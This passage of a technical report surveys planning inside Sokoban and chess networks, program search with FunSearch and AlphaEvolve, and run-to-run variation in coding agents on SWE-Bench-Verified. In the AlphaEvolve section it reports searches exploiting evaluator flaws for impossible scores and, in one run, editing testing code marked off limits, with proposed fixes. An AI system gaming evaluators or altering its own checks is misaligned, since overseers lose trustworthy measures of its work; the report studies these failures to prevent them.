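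Whether this counts as search is debatable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that DRC did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They had found no stored value for each plan, and the thinking time a level needed did not match how much work the A* planning algorithm had to do on it. The competing routes they found in 2025 are good evidence against that conclusion, but the network compares them in an unusual way.

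Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter routes scored higher. But the network usually chooses a shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, not because the values in the channels measure length. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the other two, it chose the shorter one. Saying that the network takes the shortest route would therefore correctly describe what it does on most ordinary levels, but not how it chooses.

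### How much the account explains

Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the 96 channels as storing paths. Erasing what those channels had carried over from the previous move cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. In 10,000 positions, rewriting the box channels could make the player take a different action 86.3% of the time. Rewriting the channels that hold only the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but this is less informative because those channels feed almost directly into the output.

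The account also explains a known failure. In 2024, the researchers adapted the network to larger boards and tried it on zig-zag corridors. It solved every corridor up to 15 by 15 squares but none that were larger, however many thinking steps it had. The later work showed that values fade as a path gets longer, and training on small boards had never required long paths. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve corridors up to 25 by 25. With larger multipliers, its plans could get stuck in loops.

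These results show that changing the stored plan changes the moves, but not that someone who understood the mechanism could predict the network's next move in a new level. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 channels, and they can't explain when the network leaves one box to work on another. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. This sensitivity would worry an assessor most, because two levels that look equivalent to a tester may lead to different plans.

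Random seeds also affect training here. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network in detail and examined four others trained with different seeds. All four had similar channels and kernels, but they had between 28 and 36 planning channels, compared with 38 in the main network. Most networks also had the mutual suppression between directions. The general method therefore seems stable, but an engineer who retrained the network would have to locate the channels again and check details such as which direction wins a tie.

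### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found a less complete form of planning in a much larger network, the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with tree search, but they studied the policy network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. It has about 109 million parameters, compared with 1.3 million for DRC. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

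The researchers' main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the correct move became much less likely, the network had been relying on information stored at that square. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Patching it in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect on average. A probe also identified the landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

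Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and signs that Leela considers alternative lines. The network used different parts for different types of position, so there may be no single mechanism. The evidence comes from difficult tactical puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

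A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that look-ahead operated in these puzzles much as it did in the solved ones.

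The last layers tended to favour safer moves, whereas most of the winning moves involved sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed on 129 it had previously solved. The full engine could also find the winning moves, given enough time for tree search. But anyone who had identified the look-ahead mechanism and concluded that the network would play the moves it found would have been wrong in thousands of positions.

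### From small networks to larger ones

A network's plan is unusually easy to look for in Sokoban. The rules are known, a plan is a set of directions on squares, and DRC stores its activations on a grid that matches the board. Researchers can also build a level with exactly two routes and see which one the network takes. By contrast, when a language model repairs a program, nobody can list the possible plans in advance or say where in the network each step should be.

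Internal planning may not be unique to DRC, since Bush and colleagues also report signs of it in a Sokoban-playing network of a different design. Jenner and colleagues say that their chess results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, but the results do prove that a network can learn look-ahead without researchers intending it to.

In 2026, researchers were still trying to locate plans inside language models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between reading information about future output with a probe and finding where changing that information alters what the model writes. It notes that earlier work had not settled where planning information is or whether it moves as the model runs.

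*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that the internal states of a Llama and a Qwen model partly predicted their future output in a task that involved generating random samples. Accuracy fell sharply for output further ahead. It improved as the model produced more output, which the paper interprets as the model settling on a plan. The output may instead have become more regular, and so easier to predict with or without a plan. Interventions like those in Sokoban could help distinguish between these explanations.

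Explanations of larger models also tend to cover fewer inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku hold only for the particular prompt that researchers analysed. The Sokoban account describes the network's weights, which are the same for every input. An assessor can reuse the methods from Sokoban on a larger model, but has no grounds for assuming that that model contains the same mechanism.

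### What it would add to an assurance case

An *assurance case* is the structured argument behind a claim of assurance. DRC's 99% success rate would be strong evidence in such a case if the network only faced levels like those in the test, but it doesn't measure how the network performs in a 16-by-16 corridor. Testers found the corridor failure before anyone understood it, but they first had to think of building corridors. Knowing that the stored values fade with distance gives a tester a reason to try long paths and lets an engineer identify which weights to adjust.

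A mechanistic account can also distinguish between explanations that ordinary tests can't. Tests on ordinary levels would mostly support the claim that DRC prefers short routes. Only the experiment with the partly drawn routes showed that it prefers whichever route it completes first. If the first route completed in a real application were not the shortest, that difference would belong in the assurance case.

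Reading the plan might also let an operator stop the player before an irreversible push, since the box probe from 2024 predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. But the plan is least reliable in the first few steps, when one bad push can already ruin the level, and the moves the probe misses may include the dangerous ones.

The account gives much weaker support to a claim that the network will *never* do something. Supporting that claim would require showing that nothing outside the known mechanism can change the move. The unexplained channels in DRC and the late layers in Leela are reasons to doubt that, so the claim would still need tests of the whole system.

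In Sokoban, checking the network's moves is easier than working out how it chose them. A simulator can run the network on a level, record its moves and confirm that every box ends on a target. Understanding the mechanism matters more when nobody can test the actions first, for example because the simulator is inaccurate or the surroundings change while the system is acting.

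## Computer programs evolved by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, search for computer programs. Like the genetic algorithm that produced the staff roster, they keep a population of candidates and build new ones from those that score highest, but a large language model writes the changes. A run returns source code, which an engineer can read far more easily than the weights of the Sokoban network.

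### How the loop works

The user supplies an *evaluator*, a program that scores each candidate, and a starting program, which can be trivial. In FunSearch, the user usually also writes a fixed skeleton, and the search changes only one function inside it (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

At each step, FunSearch picks two stored programs and puts them in a prompt, labelling the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1. The prompt ends with the header of an empty version 2, which the language model fills in. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or returns something invalid. Otherwise FunSearch stores the program with its score and may use it in a later prompt. The published results took about a million model outputs.

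FunSearch makes random choices at almost every step. It keeps its programs in separate populations called islands. It randomly draws an island, then a group of programs with identical scores, favouring higher scores, and then a program from that group, favouring shorter programs. The language model also samples its output at random. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

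The results of a run also depend on timing. Typically 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators run at once without waiting for each other, so the programs available for the next prompt depend on which results have already arrived. A fixed seed would therefore not be enough to repeat a run, even if the model always gave the same output for the same prompt. A later section shows that this is not guaranteed.

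AlphaEvolve uses the same basic loop as FunSearch on a larger scale, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*. It can change whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and each evaluation can take hours. It uses stronger language models and needs thousands of their outputs rather than millions. The model usually proposes edits, each of which specifies a passage of code and its replacement.

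### FunSearch and the cap-set record

A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero, where 3 counts as 0. Mathematicians want to know how large such a set can be, but they have exact answers only for vectors with up to six entries.

The skeleton builds a set one vector at a time, always adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns the priorities. There are nine vectors with two entries. If all have equal priority and ties go to the first in the list, the skeleton accepts (0,0) and (0,1) but rejects (0,2), because the three add up to (0,3), which counts as (0,0). It ends with four vectors, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and no larger set is possible. With eight entries, the same constant priority gives a set of 256 vectors. FunSearch found a priority function that gives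 512, more than any previously known cap set in that dimension.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only four of the 140 runs reached 512. A single run therefore has about a 3% chance of matching the record. There is about a 75% chance that ten runs would all miss it, and it would take about 104 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Four successes are too few to measure the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 7%, so the number of runs needed could range from about 40 to nearly 400.

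A team that tried ten runs and failed would have learned very little about whether the original claim was true. But they can check the set without repeating the search. For any two vectors in the set, only one third vector would bring the total to zero, so a short program can go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third vector is never in the set. The low success rate also means that a single disappointing run on a new problem is little evidence of what FunSearch can do.

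The rate also varies greatly between problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for *admissible sets*, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. On one such problem, 60% of runs found a set of the maximum size, and every run on admissible sets improved on the best earlier bound.

### What people learned from reading the programs

The program for one of the admissible sets treated the 12 entries of each vector as four groups of three. The researchers noticed this in the code, checked the set, and found that it stayed the same when the entries in any group were rotated. They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the space much smaller and let them work with longer vectors.

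This improved a lower bound on the *capacity*, which measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with the length of the vectors. The bound was 2.2180 before FunSearch. The first program raised it to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so there may be much larger cap sets.

This is good evidence that readable code can help. A list of the vectors contains the same symmetry, but it would have been much harder to spot. However, the code did not show why symmetric sets should be large. FunSearch favours short programs, and symmetric sets often have short descriptions, so it may find them more often even where larger asymmetric sets exist.

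FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that can take it. Several of the evolved rules do this only when the item leaves almost no space, and otherwise choose a bin with more room. This avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. A reader can therefore find a plausible explanation in the code for why the solution works.

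### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues note that some earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but those cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

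The saving becomes worthwhile when the method is applied repeatedly. Multiplying 4,096×4,096 matrices this way involves six levels of 4×4 blocks, and saving one multiplication in 49 at each level reduces the total by about 12%. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the number of multiplications for N×N matrices grows roughly as N^2.792. The exponent for Strassen's method is about 2.807.

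AlphaEvolve found the 48 multiplications indirectly, by evolving a second search program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them until they form a valid method. The evaluator ran each version of this program with several seeds and scored it on the fewest multiplications it achieved and the share of seeds that achieved them. Programs that depended less on luck therefore scored higher.

Such a program works with approximate decimals, so it might produce a method that is only nearly correct. To prevent this, the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method. Anyone can multiply out the 48 products and confirm that they combine to give the right answer for every pair of matrices. This proves the method correct but does not show that 47 multiplications are impossible. Nobody knows the minimum even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known method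 uses 23.

### The data-centre scheduling rule

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use, and engineers call this capacity *stranded*. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that scores the machines available for each job. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory, the score is

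−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and a higher score is better. The table applies the rule to an invented job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

Machine B scores worst because the job would take half its memory but only a tenth of its cores. Two such jobs would use up the memory and leave 16 cores unusable. The terms *m*/*c* and *c*/*m* penalise this imbalance.

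The researchers tested candidate rules in a simulator, using past records of jobs and machines. They then tested the chosen rule on recent data that the search had not used, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Later measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These tests are stronger than those of most systems in this report, but outsiders can't repeat the measurements because the data are internal to Google.

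Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. They say that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had made a similar argument for FunSearch, adding that neural networks are notoriously hard to verify against their design specifications.

### How far readable code explains itself

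The scheduling rule is a good test of this preference because it is only a few lines long. A reviewer can see that the formula divides by *c* and by *m*, so it fails if a job needs no processor time or no memory, and can check whether Borg ever passes it such a job. The variable names could still mislead a reader. The code calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which normally means what is left over, but they are the shares that the job would use.

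It is harder to explain why the whole rule works. The terms *c* and *m* make it rank machine C above machine A, which best fit would choose because the job fits more tightly there. The formula doesn't show why spreading jobs out in this way should strand less capacity, or why processors and memory should have equal weight. Perhaps this suits the mix of jobs at Google. A log of the search would show only that earlier rules scored lower in the simulator.

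An engineer could learn more by deleting *c* + *m* from the formula and rerunning the simulator. If the result hardly changed, those terms would need no explanation. Such experiments are easier with a four-term formula than with a network, which supports the researchers' preference. But the experiments only compare particular rules, so they can't show that no better rule exists.

The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine without room for it. A reviewer can be confident of that without understanding the formula, so this safeguard would have worked equally well if a neural network had ranked the machines.

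Readable code has a clearer advantage when experts need to check that it works for every possible input. For example, AlphaEvolve made part of a language model's software 32% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each modified version with the original on random inputs. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

### The study of 67 mathematical problems

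In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They report every problem they tried, even those attempted only briefly, which makes the study more informative than a list of record-breaking results.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved it on several. For example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The best proven upper limit is 868, so the true maximum could be much higher.

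In other cases AlphaEvolve fell short. Mathematicians have proved that the best constant in one inequality about averages of functions is about 1.5675, but AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 by itself and about 1.533 with hints. It also failed to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures, which is only weak evidence that they are true.

The results depended heavily on the user. On one problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions as soon as the researchers told it that a certain size was possible. On another, it beat the record only after they showed it code for a known construction. Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a subject consistently got better results than other users.

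The mathematicians used AlphaEvolve in two ways, which differ in how much they explain. In *generaliser mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that must work for many sizes of a problem, and the program may reveal a general pattern. For one problem in three dimensions, it found such a pattern, another AI system wrote a proof, and a third translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the third system to translate, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

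In *search mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that spend a fixed time improving the best answer so far. The final answer may come from a chain of different programs, and Georgiev and colleagues say these programs are not easy to interpret. One answer, which raised a lower bound to 0.961, is a function made of 50,000 flat steps, too irregular to plot clearly. A computer can calculate the function's score, but neither the function nor the code that found it gives an obvious reason for its shape.

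The history of that bound also shows that a record is weak evidence of where the optimum lies. AlphaEvolve first raised the bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with a different method. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer and reached 0.961.

### A flaw in an evaluator and its repair

Georgiev and colleagues sometimes found AlphaEvolve exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. The clearest case was the first problem they tried, which involves multiplying a function by a copy of itself shifted sideways by a distance between 0 and 1. The area under the product depends on the shift. The score is the smallest such area divided by the square of the area under the original function. The aim is to maximize the score, which mathematicians have proved can't exceed 0.411.

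AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because of errors in the estimates.

For example, suppose an evaluator with a similar flaw tests only shifts of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A candidate function has 20 spikes at intervals of 0.1, each 1 high and 0.01 wide. The area under it is 0.2, which squared is 0.04. At a shift of 1, ten spikes land exactly on other spikes, which gives an area of 0.1. More spikes coincide at smaller shifts, so 0.1 is the smallest area the evaluator finds, and it reports a score of 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, about six times the proven maximum. But at a shift of 0.05, which it never tests, no spikes overlap, so the area and the true score are both zero. Making the spikes half as wide would double the reported score.

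Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, with a limit on their height. This removes the flaw in the invented example. As the shift increases from one whole number of steps to the next, the area under the product changes linearly, so its smallest value must occur at a whole number of steps. Testing those shifts is therefore enough to find it.

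If the steps are 0.1 wide, the narrow spikes are not allowed. Widening them to fill the gaps gives a solid block with a score of 0.25, which is correct. If the steps are 0.01 wide, the spikes are allowed, but the evaluator must test a shift of 0.05, so they score zero. The researchers don't report rerunning their original problem with this repair, but the same restriction worked well on several related problems.

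The researchers could tell that something was wrong because they knew the score was impossible. On a problem with no proven limit, a false score might look like a new record, so a second evaluator that calculates the score differently is a useful precaution. For another problem, the researchers used both a fast evaluator with rounding errors and a slower one with exact fractions.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar problem in engineering. The programs decide what a language model should delete from its *cache*, the memory that holds intermediate results for text it has already processed. The search found two ways to exploit the same gap in the evaluator. The paper recommends measuring final performance and also directly checking basic properties of every output, such as its shape and number of items. Otherwise a program might,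 for example, score well by keeping more items than the rules allow.

At step 1,264 of a longer run, the search changed part of the testing code that was supposed to be off limits. Marking code as off limits is therefore not enough, and the software that applies the edits must reject any that change it.

Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This may be partly because a published mathematical problem is already stated exactly, while an engineer may discover a missing requirement only when a program violates it.

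### Open versions and variation between runs

Other researchers have built open systems that work in a similar way. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine when all had the same budget. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker because it relies on published scores. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve has no public version that others can rerun under matched conditions. Outsiders can't measure how often AlphaEvolve finds the mathematical objects it reported, although they can check many of the objects themselves.

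Some later systems are much simpler. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that calls a language model once per step and keeps no population of programs. The paper claims ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, for a total of $28. A separate program checks each packing, so the claim doesn't depend on trusting the search.

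Repeated runs are becoming normal in these studies, but there are often only a few of them. *TurboEvolve* reports the mean and standard deviation of the best scores from five runs. Five runs are enough to show typical performance on many problems, but they would miss a result as rare as FunSearch's 512-vector cap set about 87% of the time. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* calls the result of its longest search only suggestive, because it comes from a single run.

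On one of the easier problems, Georgiev and colleagues averaged the results of 10 to 100 runs for each setting. The results were noisy, but runs with more parallel processes generally beat the previous record sooner, at a higher total cost. The cheapest way to beat it was to run a small language model many times, for a few dollars.

Low variation between runs can also be a warning sign. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), researchers had a language model modify a program 300 times in a row, and ran 30 of these chains for each of four prompts. The 30 chains for each prompt behaved very similarly. With one prompt, each chain produced an average of 269 different programs with 140 underlying structures. With another, the average was only 1.7 structures, so most chains spent all 300 steps on variations of one or two designs.

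Changing the prompt, unlike changing the seed, would reveal how narrow the search from the second prompt was. Changing the language model might also help, since Georgiev and colleagues found that using only the strongest models sometimes gave worse results than occasionally including a cheaper one. They suggest that the cheaper model's ideas, though usually worse, added variety.

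## Language-model agents that repair software

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve call a language model from inside a loop that programmers wrote, and an evaluator scores every candidate. A coding agent gives the model much more control. Given a description of a bug, the model decides which files to read, which commands to run and when to stop, and the run ends with a change to the code, called a patch. An agent usually develops one solution instead of keeping a population of candidates, so the patch depends heavily on its early choices.

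### How an agent searches

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the *temperature*. As in simulated annealing, a higher temperature gives worse-scoring options a better chance. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2.

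At temperature 0 the sampling formula would divide by zero, so most programs take the token with the highest score instead. This leaves no random draw for a seed to control, and many users expect the same output every time.

The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible continuations of only 20 tokens.

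An ordinary program called a *scaffold* surrounds the model. It supplies the instructions and tools, detects commands in the model's output, runs them and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. A small difference in the wording of a command can therefore change what the model reads next. Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query for customers whose status is "active" with one for customers who are "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens but return different records, and every later step depends on those records.

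### Sixty thousand repair attempts

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much this matters on SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems reported in real software projects. The agent has to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether it has succeeded.

The study tested three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with further training for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger model built for the same purpose. The study combined each model with two scaffolds, its own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and ran each pair both at the temperature the model's developers suggest and at 0. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations on 500 problems produced 60,000 trajectories, with 1.88 million tool calls.

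Most published scores come from a single run. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The table shows four of the configurations.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
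| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

In all six combinations of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the suggested temperature, so setting the temperature to 0 did not make the agents more repeatable. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score with nano-agent by 11 points, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at either setting.

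The median standard deviation was about 1.5 points. If two equally good agents each had one run, their scores would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. The choice of scaffold can change a score by far more than 2 points. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, so a score reflects the combination of model and scaffold, not the model alone.

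Runs on the same problem soon diverged. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. Their output was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run proposed searching for a particular class (a unit of code), and the other proposed checking the source code. The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the run put the new code in the wrong place and broke the syntax. The second run searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the problem.

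The benchmark itself has faults. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A problem that an agent never solves may therefore be one where the tests reject good patches. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These faults don't explain why the same agent gets different scores on different runs, because the tests stay the same.

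### One success in five, or five in five

An average score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same problems every time, but two other measures help. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a single attempt, both equal the success rate.

Suppose an agent has made *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them succeeded. The standard estimates consider every possible group of *k* attempts from the *n*. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*,

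pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

There are 252 ways to choose five of the agent's ten attempts. If five attempts succeeded, only one of those groups contains all five failures, so pass@5, the chance that at least one of the five chosen attempts succeeded, is 251/252, or 99.6%. Only one group contains all five successes, so pass^5, the chance that all five succeeded, is 1/252, or 0.4%. The agent would suit someone who needs one good patch and can recognise it, but not someone who needs it to work every time.

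Raising the success rate of one half to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 1/32, or 3.1%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this simpler method amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so that one lucky success can count several times, and that it overestimates pass^5 on average. The estimate from groups is correct on average but very rough for a single problem. An agent with 5 successes in 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, and so a true pass^5 anywhere from almost zero to about 35%. The estimates become useful when averaged over many problems.

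DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4% on R2E-Gym at its usual temperature. The agent solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. It therefore solved about 37% of problems on some attempts but not others, but its overall score varied by only a few points from run to run because changes on individual problems mostly cancelled out.

If the agent had had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 88% of problems at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and only 0.5% all five times (pass^5). The actual figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves many of the problems and almost never solves many others. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent, solving 63.5% of problems on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts and 49.1% all five times.

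More attempts on the same problems can't show how the agent would do on different ones. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for performance on tasks in general, but the correct figure was 7.3 points because there were only 20 tasks. Once a company has a few runs of each problem, it would usually learn more about how an agent will perform on its own software from extra problems than from extra runs.

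### Why temperature 0 does not make a run repeatable

At temperature 0 the rule for choosing a token is deterministic, but the scores may differ slightly between runs because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer that keeps only three significant figures adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, the total is 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 at each step. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

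Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. A GPU processing only one request may split each long sum among several cores so that they don't sit idle, whereas many requests provide enough work for each core to compute a whole sum. The order of addition therefore depends on the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. Since a public server combines requests from many users, the scores for one user's prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service.

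*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a language-model server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests. The server is non-deterministic only to the individual user, who sees one prompt and not the rest of the batch. The paper also argues that an earlier common explanation, that the order of additions depends on which core finishes first, is mostly wrong for language models. When the company repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical.

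To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab ran a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 with the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference is harmless, but an equally small one in a coding agent's output could change which file the agent opens.

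A tiny change in the scores usually has no effect, because one token is well ahead of the others, but it can change the output when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's next word was either "know" or "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model wrote "know". In another, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it wrote "have".

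Rounding also affects runs above temperature 0, where it changes the probability of choosing each token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these probabilities directly, using four models and several types of GPU. The variation was similar for all of them. It was largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller for those close to 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues suggest that one run might therefore be enough to estimate how sensitive a model is to rounding on a given task, by counting the tokens with intermediate probabilities.

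Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents vary from run to run at temperature 0. They did not separate the effect of rounding from the effects of the tools and computers the agents worked on, which can also behave differently each time, so their results do not show how much of the variation would disappear if the model's scores were exactly repeatable.

### Hardware and number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 on mathematics and programming problems, varying only the GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size across 12 combinations. They also compared number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit FP32 keeps about seven.

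One model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations with BF16, and zero with FP32. The BF16 figure is partly due to the set's small size, since each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On a larger set of 500, the same model's standard deviation with BF16 was about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their text, compared with only 2.2% with FP32. Most of the differences in wording evidently didn't change whether the final answer was correct.

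These models answered questions without using tools. An agent acts on what it writes, so a difference in wording has more chances to change the result, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. It makes ties less likely to flip, but it can't guarantee identical results because the order of the sums can still vary.

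### The price of exact repeatability

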